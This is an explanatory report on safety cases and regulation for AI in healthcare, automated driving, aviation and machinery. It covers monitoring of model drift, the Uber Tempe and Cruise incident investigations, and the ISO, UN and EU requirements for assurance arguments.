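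England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the safety case for digital technology between the company that makes a product and the organisation that uses it. Under the DCB0129 standard, the manufacturer assesses the clinical risks of its design and writes a case that can serve every customer. Under DCB0160, each hospital writes its own case for the product as its staff will use it. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, carry out the assessments for both the manufacturer and the hospital.

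Responsibility is divided this way because the manufacturer knows how it trained the tumour model, but only the hospital knows which X-ray machines it has and how many films its radiologists read in an hour. The danger is that neither side takes responsibility for a safeguard. For example, if the manufacturer relies on a radiologist to examine every unmarked X-ray, the hospital has to employ enough radiologists to do so. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that manufacturers must tell hospitals which risk controls they are passing on to them.

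The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends that the manufacturer and the hospital agree who will monitor the model for declining performance and who will manage changes. If a manufacturer claims it can monitor the model without the hospital's help, the hospital should ask for clear evidence. Manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device also have legal duties to monitor it in use. Britain strengthened these duties from 16 June 2025, according to the MHRA's *Summary of main changes introduced with the post-market surveillance statutory instrument* (2025).

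The current versions of both DCB standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" these versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply and, in February 2026, extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to apply this duty to future revisions. It also acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI. The public consultation on revising them, described in NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, opened on 29 June 2026 and closed on 11 September. Since April 2026, the clinical safety officer named in the NHS's assessment form for suppliers no longer has to take NHS Digital's own training, as reported in HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create "simpler,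 more trusted pathway"* (2026).

Many hospitals do not follow the existing standards. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Of the technologies for which they received assurance data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. No central body monitors compliance. The survey covered all digital health technologies, not just AI, and a missing safety case does not prove that a technology is dangerous. But it leaves the hospital with no stated claims to check when the technology's performance changes.

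Staffing explains part of the problem. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a follow-up by the same researchers, who found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The original survey found an average of 107 technologies per trust, so each full-time officer would cover about 82 and have less than three working days a year for each. The researchers think even this overstates the time available, because officers typically do the work alongside other jobs. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, to enforce the standards.

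### A drifting miss rate

A learned component can get worse without any visible fault. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that accuracy can fall when the incoming data change, while standard measures such as processor and memory use stay normal. The hospital therefore needs measurements that test the claims in its assurance case. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement that has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold undermines the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

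Suppose the tumour software's case contains two claims:

- **Claim M:** The software misses at most 5% of the cancers visible on X-ray.
- **Claim S:** After a radiologist's check, at most 2% of these cancers go unreported.

Claim S depends on claim M and on evidence that radiologists catch 60% of the cancers the software misses (5% × 0.40 = 2%). In tests before release, the software missed 4% of cancers. Each quarter, the hospital takes 200 cancers that doctors have confirmed by other means and counts how many the software missed. At the start of the third quarter, the hospital begins using a new X-ray machine.

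| Quarter | Cancers missed by the software | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 200 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 9 of 200 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 14 of 200 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 18 of 200 | 9.0% |

If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, chance would produce 14 or more misses in about 13% of quarters, but 18 or more in only about 1%. The third quarter is therefore ambiguous, while the fourth is strong evidence that claim M is false. Claim S then fails too. If radiologists still catch 60% of the misses, 3.6% of cancers now go unreported (9% × 0.40). In a year with 800 cancers, that is 29 patients instead of the 16 the medical director accepted.

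The hospital finds the cause when it separates the fourth-quarter results by machine. The software missed 12 of 50 cancers on the new machine (24%) and 6 of 150 on the others (4%). The hospital can narrow the claim to the older machines and keep using the software there, but should switch it off on the new one.

With a single threshold of 16 misses, the third quarter's results would have passed. A threshold of 13 would have prompted an investigation three months earlier. If the true rate were still 4%, it would also raise a false alarm in about 6% of quarters, or roughly once every four years. That is rare enough to accept. The hospital is supposed to be showing that the claim is true, so it should not wait for proof that the claim is false. It could investigate at 13 misses and withdraw the system at 16.

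Even the lower threshold works slowly, because doctors can take months to confirm a cancer. Cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed are found last, so early figures understate the miss rate. Indicators that track the conditions a claim depends on give faster warning. A check against a list of approved X-ray machines would have flagged the new machine on its first day.

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, documenting and governing models in use. They found that these tools often cover isolated parts of a model's life but rarely connect warnings from a running system to the people accountable for it.

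### Approving a retrained model

The manufacturer could retrain the model on images from the new machine, but the hospital would need fresh results for every machine and a new measurement of how many misses its radiologists catch. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses at most 5% of cancers on the new machine, the testers would need 59 cancers with no misses, or 124 with two. At 50 cancers a quarter, collecting 59 would take about three and a half months, and collecting 124 would take about seven and a half.

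If a regulator reviewed every retrained version from the beginning, manufacturers might put off fixing known faults. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

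For the tumour software, a plan might allow the release of a version retrained for a new type of X-ray machine only if it met the 5% limit on that machine and did no worse than the previous version on the others. A change from adult to child patients would need a new application, because it would alter the software's intended use.

Under such a plan, the regulator judges the test in advance instead of judging each version, so a weak test could let through a series of poor versions. The hospital still decides whether to install each update, and it may have good reason not to install one that the manufacturer has permission to release.

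### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

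| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle". |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path. |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second. |
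| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel. The car is travelling at 63 km/h. |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded an object's past positions each time it changed the classification, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its operators to expect it, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

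Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. They expected the operator to intervene during that second, but gave her no alert when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 70 km/h. If it had immediately braked at the full 7 m/s² that Uber allowed, it would have hit her at below 30 km/h. But a second limit, on how quickly braking could build up, would have kept the impact speed at about 56 km/h. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

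Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised how badly people monitor automation that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the videos. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez, who had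 driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance award.

Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own system's braking and removed the second operator. Each decision made safety depend more on the claim that the remaining operator would watch the road throughout her shift, and Uber already had evidence against that claim.

### What a safety management system does

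A safety management system is an organisation's standing procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks. The NTSB describes four parts of such a system and found weaknesses in all of them at Uber.

| Part | Purpose | At Uber in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets methods, roles and rules | No formal safety plan; the head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field |
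| Safety risk management | Decides which controls each risk needs | Disabled the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it |
| Safety assurance | Checks that controls work and looks for new risks | Rarely reviewed the videos of operators |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates the rules | Did not ask operators to sign the phone policy individually |

A safety case needs a system for monitoring and response to supply much of its evidence. For example, the claim that operators watch the road would need regular results from cameras that monitor them, and someone would have to respond when those results showed that operators weren't watching.

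After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which shows that the original conflict was solvable. It set up a new safety department, independent of the development team. When Uber simulated the crash with revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point at which the real impact occurred. This is evidence that Uber repaired a known fault, but it doesn't show that the system was safe in other situations. Uber expected to have a full safety management system by 2024, but before then it sold the division to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

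No independent assessor had to approve Uber's tests. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission or explain how they would keep operators attentive, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB does not assign fault or liability. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Only the backup driver, Vasquez, was convicted. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment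 in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### Cruise's account of a collision

The next major case involved an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly registered a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after many minor collisions, but not when a person is under the car.

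Cruise staff showed a video of the collision to officials from several agencies the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had planned to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator.

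California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million, also for how it reported the collision rather than for the collision itself.

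Regulators depend on a company's incident reports because the company holds the sensor records. An incident procedure should therefore specify which facts a report must contain, such as every movement of the car until it finally comes to rest. Someone who is not responsible for the company's reputation should compare the report with the records before the company sends it.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

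Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in positions like Vasquez's. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, these people absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the system's reputation. In 2024, Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues similarly warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", legally responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations that they can neither fully understand nor control.

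Habli and colleagues note that developers of partly automated systems have often treated human oversight as a central safeguard. Experiments on automation bias show that this safeguard can be weak. After an accident, though, investigators can usually identify a moment when the operator could have intervened, since intervening was the operator's job. If the operator bears the blame, the company has less reason to fix the design or the working conditions that made the error likely.

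The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, which he called a responsibility gap. The developers of a learning system cannot fully predict its behaviour and its operators cannot fully control it, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame. Crumple zones are one way people fill that gap. One reply to Matthias is that somebody still chose to release an unpredictable system. If the safety case names the person who accepted the residual risk, that person can answer for the choice even if they could not have foreseen the particular error.

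The Tempe crash is a difficult example for critics of moral crumple zones because Vasquez was watching television while in charge of a moving car, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Her conviction can be fair even if the way the company was treated is not. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on her case, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. An operator watching the road would not have had to, but one relying on the car's alert would have had only 0.2 seconds to react.

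Another objection is that employees often do not pay the compensation themselves. In England, the hospital normally pays for a radiologist's negligence. The radiologist is more likely to face a disciplinary case, a criminal charge or the distress of having harmed a patient than to pay damages. Shielding people from all blame is also risky, because they may become less attentive. The claim about clinicians remains largely a prediction, based more on legal reasoning and a few accidents in other fields than on court decisions about medical AI.

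Several remedies would move liability towards those with more control. A hospital's contract could require the manufacturer to cover losses from model errors within the intended use. Hospitals have most bargaining power before they buy, so the original contract should include this duty. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company answerable instead. A no-fault fund could pay injured patients without requiring them to prove who was negligent, but manufacturers would have little financial reason to improve unless contributions were linked to each product's record.

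Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the software could give the clinician information to discuss with the patient, instead of a recommendation to approve. This gives her more control, although it may save less time.

The safety case can help by requiring a developer who counts a person as a safeguard to show that the person meets the five conditions for catching an error. A manager should then accept responsibility in writing for the errors the person will still miss. Under this rule, someone at Uber would have had to sign a statement that a lone operator, whom supervisors rarely checked, would keep watching the road.

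## What standards and laws ask the case to show

No rule in Arizona required Uber to write a safety case before it tested its cars there in 2018. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that would require a safety case before an automated driving system could be approved, and other sectors are drafting their own requirements for learned components. As of December 2026, several of these documents were still proposals or did not yet apply. Developers have to know what each one requires, whether it is binding yet, and how much of the safety argument they must work out themselves.

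### What compliance proves

A standard is a published agreement among experts, and it binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires compliance. Complying with a standard makes a product safe only if the standard's requirements are sufficient.

Decades of safe flight suggest that following a prescribed development process produces safe aviation software. Standards for learned components are too new to have such a record. The developers of detector B, a hypothetical stop-sign detector that completely misses one sign in 20, could keep a full log, check their labels, hire independent testers and exceed the required average precision of 0.90. An auditor checking these steps would find nothing missing, because the mistake is in the requirement itself.

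Compliance is still useful evidence, provided the safety case specifies which claim it supports. If the computer in the packing hall's camera meets a functional safety standard, that supports a claim about how often its hardware fails, but not any claim about detecting workers in grey overalls.

### Three standards for one car

Carmakers divide the causes of a dangerous failure among three documents. Suppose a driverless car fails to see a stop sign.

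| Why the car misses the sign | Document that covers the cause |
|---|---|
| A faulty memory chip corrupts the camera image. | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun dazzles a camera that is working as designed. | ISO 21448 |
| The training images included no faded signs. | ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 21448 |

ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise without any fault, because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both to AI. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

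ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so, like AMLAS, it relies on others having identified the right safety requirements.

A standard for brake hoses can specify the pressure at which a hose may burst, but ISO explains that AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for requirements that detailed. Developers must therefore write an assurance argument for their own project. ISO's document has chapters on structuring and evaluating that argument, and on re-evaluating it once the car is in use.

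PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO must replace or withdraw a PAS within six years.

### The stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also use. The requirements are nearly the same as theirs, but here each piece of work meets a demand in the specification.

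| ISO/PAS 8800 asks developers to | In the example |
|---|---|
| Trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle requirement or a possible cause of failure | The required detection rate comes from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. |
| Trace each data requirement to an AI safety requirement | The data must include every viable combination of the conditions in the robustness requirement. |
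| Justify the choice of AI technology | The team chooses a YOLO detector because this type has worked in other automated vehicles. |
| Verify the model against its requirements | People outside the development team assemble the verification data, including fog combined with hidden signs in low light. |
| Report any conditions in which the model falls short | The vehicle's engineers receive a list of known weaknesses so that they can add other safeguards. |

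Hawkins builds the argument in five fragments, one for each phase of the work. The example assumes that engineers deal elsewhere with hardware failures and faults in the computer that runs the model, and it does not address every requirement in the specification.

Even in a careful example, the specification leaves much to reviewers' judgement. The detector in the example must spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence is that its average precision stays at 0.90 or above until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's own scale. That result doesn't measure human drivers. To support the comparison, the team could show drivers the same hazy images and record how many signs they recognise.

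The false-alarm requirement is also badly worded. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits false detections in 99 frames out of 100. The intended limit is presumably 1%, as in Paterson and colleagues' version. The requirement traces correctly to the hazard of a rear-end collision, so checking traceability alone would not catch the error.

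The developers also start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck's perception system, which reduces the training needed. They judge the two vehicles' surroundings similar enough for this to be safe. But their data requirements apply only to the new images, not to those used to train the truck's network. If the network learned an error from the old images, the new training may not remove it, so the case needs either evidence about the old data or tests for errors the network might have kept.

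The specification refers developers to established testing methods, including dividing inputs into classes that the software should treat alike. A developer can follow this method by putting all images of light rain in one class, but must still explain in the argument why a few of those images can represent the rest.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside a vehicle, while UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers an entire autonomous product. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, UL 4600 calls for a safety case based on claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it, and gives guidance on topics such as software tools and safety culture.

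UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. The list helps reveal omissions. For example, a prompt about people already inside the danger zone would have exposed the gap in the packing hall's case. However, a developer can answer a prompt poorly, so the assessor still has to judge the reasoning.

ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 system does not need one within its operating domain. One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. The scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* exempts systems that were already in use or under development when the document was published. A company with an established fleet can therefore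 choose not to apply the document without breaching it, although a reviewer could still ask why.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules with a shared technical basis. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, at level 3 and above.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle's design before anyone can sell the vehicle. These countries include Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for other countries, including the United States, Canada and China, and each decides whether to write it into national law.

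The forum has adopted Regulation No. 185, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The regulation can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable safety risks and to run a safety management system.

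The UN rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft GTR's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft set no quantitative performance limits and required no particular technology. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

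The manufacturer's safety case therefore carries most of the weight. Summaries of the texts and their amendments show what it has to contain or draw on:

- **Operating domain:** where the system may drive, on what kinds of road, at what speeds, in what weather and light, and among what other traffic.
- **Argument:** claims, reasoning and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk in that domain.
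- **Failures:** how the system responds when something breaks, for example by using a backup or switching off some automated functions.
- **Tests:** results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with the scope and limits of each simulator on record.

Draft guidance on the rules, proposed by the European Commission and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggests measuring a test programme's coverage by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules. It also states that none of these is a robust measure by itself. For instance, a programme could include every type of junction without testing one in the rain.

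According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), the rules also assume that the software does not learn while it drives. This assumption suits methods such as AMLAS, whose evidence is about a fixed model.

### A competent and careful driver

The UN rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard resembles the first of the three options in the Law Commission's consultation.

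The non-profit Consumer Reports (2026) objected, in comments to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. A guidance proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose the method, but they should explain how they determine and apply the benchmark. They may compare the system with data on a population of drivers or with the behaviour expected of a good driver in particular situations. The proposal does not presume that either approach is better.

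The two approaches can give different results. The insurers' study of Waymo found that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Suppose that drunk, distracted and speeding drivers drive 10% of the miles and have a third of the crashes. The other drivers then have about 3.0 crashes per million miles (4.06 × ⅔ ÷ 0.9). A system with 3.5 would be safer than the average driver but would fail a benchmark based on these other drivers.

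Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A careful driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 28 metres. If the system with 2.5 crashes per million miles takes 1.5 seconds to react, it needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian. It passes the comparison of crash rates because it rarely makes other mistakes, but it fails the comparison of behaviour. A manufacturer free to choose its method could choose the one its system passes. The safety case should therefore give results for both, or explain why one does not apply.

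### Who checks the case

Under the UN Regulation, a national approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may review it instead, depending on the country (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer's safety management system is also subject to audit. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, internal and external, that cover the system from development to use on the road.

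An audit of this kind checks whether the company has working procedures for finding and controlling risks. It would probably have caught Uber's failure to review its videos of operators, but it would not reveal that a detector misses faded stop signs unless the auditors also looked at test results.

Assessors can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Under the draft guidance, they may base scenarios on the claims in the safety case and may test inside the operating domain, at its boundary or beyond it. They may also test in simulation, as far as the simulator allows. If they use the manufacturer's simulator, its errors will affect the tests too, so at least some tests should take place on a track.

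Countries that apply the UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in another without a second review. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive approved vehicles, and the UK's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A weak review in one country could therefore allow an unsafe system onto the roads in many others.

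American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after cars are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case there could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the usual sense.

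NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, last published in 2017. The new version may include chapters on the safety case and the safety management system, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The public comment period is due to close in July 2027.

### Reporting after approval

The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operating domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the events manufacturers must report. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Vehicles must carry a recorder that stores data on the system's performance.

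These reports can test the safety case's claims only if they include how far the cars drove, because ten collisions in a million miles is a hundred times the rate of ten in a hundred million. Consumer Reports asks that any American reporting scheme include mileage, whether the car had left its operating domain, and whether staff were assisting it remotely.

Collisions are also too rare to give early warning, so regulators are interested in near misses and risky driving. The European Commission tested two such indicators on data from a US study of human drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In distinguishing crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the ROC curve of 0.883, and the time to collision had one of 0.832. A driverless car may keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and still fail to recognise a stop sign, so a safety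 case would need other indicators to support a claim that the car recognises stop signs.

### What the UN rules leave unsettled

The rules are new, and their drafters are still finding problems. In September 2026, the UK compared the rules' requirements with their assessment provisions. It found some requirements that assessors are not instructed to check, and some checks with no matching requirement. A manufacturer's safety case should still cover the unchecked requirements, because a car could violate them.

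In a paper, Japan raised the issue of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Such a system may have no separate stop-sign detector, so developers cannot require one component to detect signs in 95% of frames. They could require the whole car to stop at stop signs, but they would then lose the intermediate checks that make a safety case easier to review. Japan also noted that after an accident, it is difficult to reproduce the failure and find its cause. It proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules later.

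The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", which would regulate how companies handle data, development, testing and changes to a model, so that each model update would not need separate approval. As with the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, safety would depend heavily on how good the approved procedure is.

The UK has also begun to consider approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle that carries it. A supplier could then avoid a full assessment for every model of car. But the paper warns that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker would still have to show that the supplier's assumptions hold for its own camera positions and brake performance.

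The official guidance was still a draft when it went to a UN working party in September 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Aviation's proposed rules

Europe has no final aviation rules for learned components yet. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. The act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to aircraft, but aviation rules are expected to take them into account. EASA wants to start with the areas of aviation identified in the act and extend the framework to others later.

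The proposal builds on several years of EASA concept papers, which sort AI by its relationship with people.

| Level | Role of the AI | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Software highlights the runway on a pilot's display. |
| 2 | Works in a team with a person | Software proposes and flies a new route, and the pilot can overrule it. |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human supervision | A cargo drone chooses its own emergency landing site. |

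The objectives become more demanding as the AI gets more authority. These levels of authority are separate from the integrity levels of conventional software, because even a level 1 system can contribute to a catastrophe. For example, if a display highlights a taxiway as the runway, a pilot who trusts it may land there.

The main technical demand is learning assurance, a planned set of activities to find and correct errors in how a model learns. Developers define the operating domain and the data it requires, check the data, train the model and verify that it performs well on data not used in training. They verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The steps largely match those of AMLAS, although EASA presents them as objectives for an applicant to meet, while AMLAS presents them as claims in an argument.

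EASA's concept papers also treat explanations as a separate requirement, with two audiences. Engineers and investigators need enough information to understand the model's behaviour during development or after an incident. Pilots and other users need explanations that arrive in time and help with their current task. Meeting these objectives would support claims about investigation and oversight, but not a claim about how often the system fails.

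That failure rate is the hardest part of an aviation case. Under learning assurance, regulators would have to trust rigorous development, as they do for conventional software, before learned components have a safety record to support that trust. Regulators could build this record before having to rely on it by limiting early approvals to functions with a conventional backup.

Industry is writing a companion standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to give developers a detailed process for machine learning that regulators can accept, as DO-178C does for conventional software. The standard and the further concept paper that EASA issued in June 2026 are both still drafts. Developers can use them as guides, but cannot yet cite compliance with either as an accepted means of certification.

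### AI in products sold in the EU

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment. The requirements for high-risk systems cover much of what a good safety case contains. Providers must manage risks and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also keep technical documentation and logs, help users interpret the output, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness.

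The act does not require an argument that connects these items. A provider could submit a thorough risk assessment, good data and excellent test results without explaining why the tests address the risks. Writing an assurance case is a sensible way to find such gaps.

Under the requirement for human oversight, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual and a training course might help a provider show compliance, but to show safety, the case needs a measured rate at which real users catch the model's errors.

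In 2026, the EU amended the act to postpone these requirements by a year, to August 2028, for AI embedded in regulated products. The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so developers who classified a system under the original text have to check whether it still meets the definition. The safety case has to cover any AI function whose failure can contribute to a hazard, whatever its legal category.

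The amendments also moved machinery to sector law, so requirements for AI in machines will come through the machinery rules instead of directly from the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, long before the postponed AI requirements.

That date could matter a great deal for the packing hall's camera. Manufacturers may certify many machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The camera uses machine learning to perform a safety function, but it is less clear whether it is "self-evolving", because its parameters stay fixed between updates. The manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body before selling the camera. The hazard is the same on either reading, so an independent assessment would be worthwhile even if the law did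 not require one.

The regulation requires a risk assessment and technical documentation, but not a safety case by that name. For machines controlled by sensor data, the documentation must describe the system's limits, data and testing. Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The machines must also record data about safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

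### Medical devices, industrial control and nuclear plants

In the EU, most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an independent assessment before sale. Manufacturers supply a risk management file and clinical evidence, then monitor the product in use. The AI Act will add to these requirements. In the United States, the FDA has recommended an explicit assurance case for infusion pumps but does not generally require one for AI. The English health service is unusual in asking for safety cases from both manufacturers, under DCB0129, and hospitals, under DCB0160.

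Factories and other industrial sites use general functional safety standards, written for systems whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers how AI might fit these standards. According to ISO, the report classifies AI by the task it performs and by how far existing standards can be used to demonstrate its safety. An AI model that controls when the robot arm stops performs the safety function itself. If a conventional scanner stops the arm and the AI only plans the order of boxes, the AI affects safety less directly, though a bad plan could bring people to the boundary more often.

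Existing standards are sufficient for the simplest class of AI technology. More complex models need additional methods, and some may have no known adequate methods. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but does not set requirements. A related specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set them.

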